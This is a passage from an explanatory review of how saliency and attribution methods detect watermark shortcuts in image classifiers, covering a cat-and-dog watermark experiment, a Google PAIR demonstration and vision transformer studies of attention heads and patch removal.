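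Using zero as the reference may explain much of the result with integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. Zero lightness is black, so a dark photograph is closer to the reference than a light one. With a reference lightness of 0.5, dark and light photographs would be equally far from it on average, and both might score higher than normal ones.

Hue causes a separate problem because it is circular. Hues of 0.01 and 0.99 are almost the same red, but a method that multiplies by pixel values treats one as 99 times as large as the other. This puts an arbitrary amount of attribution in the denominator. It can't explain the difference between dark and light photographs, though, because adjusting lightness leaves hue unchanged.

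### How far the conclusion reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that salience dominates these maps, largely independently of the model. The experiment is good evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't prove that a network has learned a shortcut. It is weaker evidence that the maps contain little information about the network, because the score omits some of that information.

Relative importance uses absolute values, which discard the direction of each pixel's effect. Suppose four watermark pixels have the following attributions for the dog class.

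| Network | Signed attributions | Mean absolute value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 8 |
| Balanced | +2, −2, +2, −2 | 2 | 0 |

Both watermarks look equally important when attributions are measured by absolute value, but only the class-linked one raises the score for dogs. In a balanced network, the watermark's positive and negative contributions might well cancel, since training doesn't reward favouring either class when the watermark is present. Clark and colleagues could check this by summing the signed attributions over the watermark. The check would be most meaningful for integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to a change in the output.

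The watermark was also only partly predictive. With an 80/20 split and equally common classes, it provides

$$1 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.28$$

bits of information about the class, out of the 1 bit needed to identify it. The animal itself provides more, so even a perfect map should give much of its attribution to the animal. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control the information in the rest of the photograph. They chose this design partly to stay close to the horse case, and because earlier benchmarks had already controlled everything that could predict the class, including XAI-TRIS with its tetromino shapes.

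A stronger link between watermark and class might have produced clearer differences between the maps. *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a 2022 online demonstration by Google's PAIR research group, put a watermark on 0%, 50% or 100% of the cat photographs used in training and on none of the dog photographs. Its score was the proportion of the pixels with the highest 0.5% of squared gradients that fell inside the watermark's rectangle. When all the cat photographs in training had the watermark, most of these pixels lay in the rectangle, and the maps often highlighted that corner even on photographs without the watermark. When half of them had it, the maps rarely highlighted the corner if it was empty.

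This suggests that maps can respond more to training than they did in Clark and colleagues' cat and dog experiment. The stronger class link could explain the difference, and so could the method, since Clark and colleagues didn't test the plain gradient or its square. Google PAIR scored no other method on these networks, so its demonstration doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Clark and colleagues used one small type of network, with three convolutional layers, and left all methods at their default settings. They argue that this matches ordinary use, and that nobody searching for an unknown shortcut can tune a method on the correct answer. But the results may depend heavily on the network. Adebayo and colleagues had found that even gradient maps can trace edges if a network is simple enough. Nie and colleagues found that max-pooling, which Clark and colleagues' networks used,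 lets deconvolution redraw the image. Larger networks, or networks pre-trained on ImageNet, might give different results.

Most importantly, the experiment doesn't separate the watermark's real effect on the output from image structure that a method merely copies. Even a network trained without the watermark may respond to it, and a balanced network may use it as a suppressor, so a high score can partly reflect a real effect.

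Clark and colleagues had every test photograph with and without the watermark, so they could have checked whether relative importance tracks how much the watermark changes each network's class score. The AUROC can't measure that change, because a watermark that raised every dog and cat score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

### Text and watermarks in vision transformers

Two studies of vision transformers are relevant to these questions, although neither repeats the cat and dog experiment. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and combines them through many attention heads. Each head uses weights to determine how much information it takes from each patch. The weights can be drawn as a map, but unlike an attribution, they don't measure how much each patch affects the output.

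*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined all 144 heads of a transformer trained on ImageNet photographs. One head stood out on chest X-rays because it often concentrated on text in the top left corner. In 123 of 200 X-rays, it gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the centre of the image.

Contrast predicted this behaviour better than brightness did. The affected X-rays had more contrast in the corner but were darker on average than the others. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi replaced the corner with a texture estimated from its surroundings, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected X-rays and hardly changed in the others.

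They conclude that the head responds to the text itself. However, replacing the text also removes its contrast. When they covered the corner with plain grey instead, the head's attention to the corner increased, although no text remained. They treat this as a flaw of the grey patch, but it suggests that the head responds to contrast of any kind.

Retraining the whole network on X-rays hardly changed the head either. It still concentrated on the corner in 121 of the 123 affected X-rays. Clark and colleagues found something similar in convolutional networks, where the watermark stood out after every kind of training.

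It is also unclear whether the head affected any diagnosis. In a similar transformer trained to diagnose chest X-rays, Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off this head and two others they suspected of the same behaviour. The diagnosis changed in 9.8% of the affected X-rays and 11.7% of the others. They believe other parts of the network carry the same information about the text. A simpler explanation is that the diagnoses didn't depend on the text. Comparing the diagnoses before and after erasing the text would help decide between these explanations.

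Vision transformers also make it possible to measure a patch's effect without painting over it. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove one patch at a time from the list that the network receives. If $\hat{y}$ is the network's confidence in the correct class and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ is its confidence without patch $k$, the patch's influence is

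$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

The network accepts a shorter list of patches, so the method needs no replacement colour. The score depends only on how the output changes, so high stored values or sharp edges alone can't give a patch a high score. Kang and colleagues compared how strongly ImageNet networks relied on patches inside and outside the box around the object, and they name watermarks as a common source of influence from outside the box.

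Like occlusion, removing one patch at a time can miss a watermark that covers several patches. When Google PAIR used occlusion on a coarse grid, covering the corner changed the prediction, but on a finer grid the map no longer highlighted the corner, although the network still relied on the watermark. If the watermark's position is known, removing all of its patches together would avoid this problem.

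Kang and colleagues compared networks with different training methods, not networks trained with and without a watermark. Training vision transformers on the three versions of the cat and dog data would let researchers directly compare the influence of the watermark's patches with the attribution that a saliency method gives those patches.
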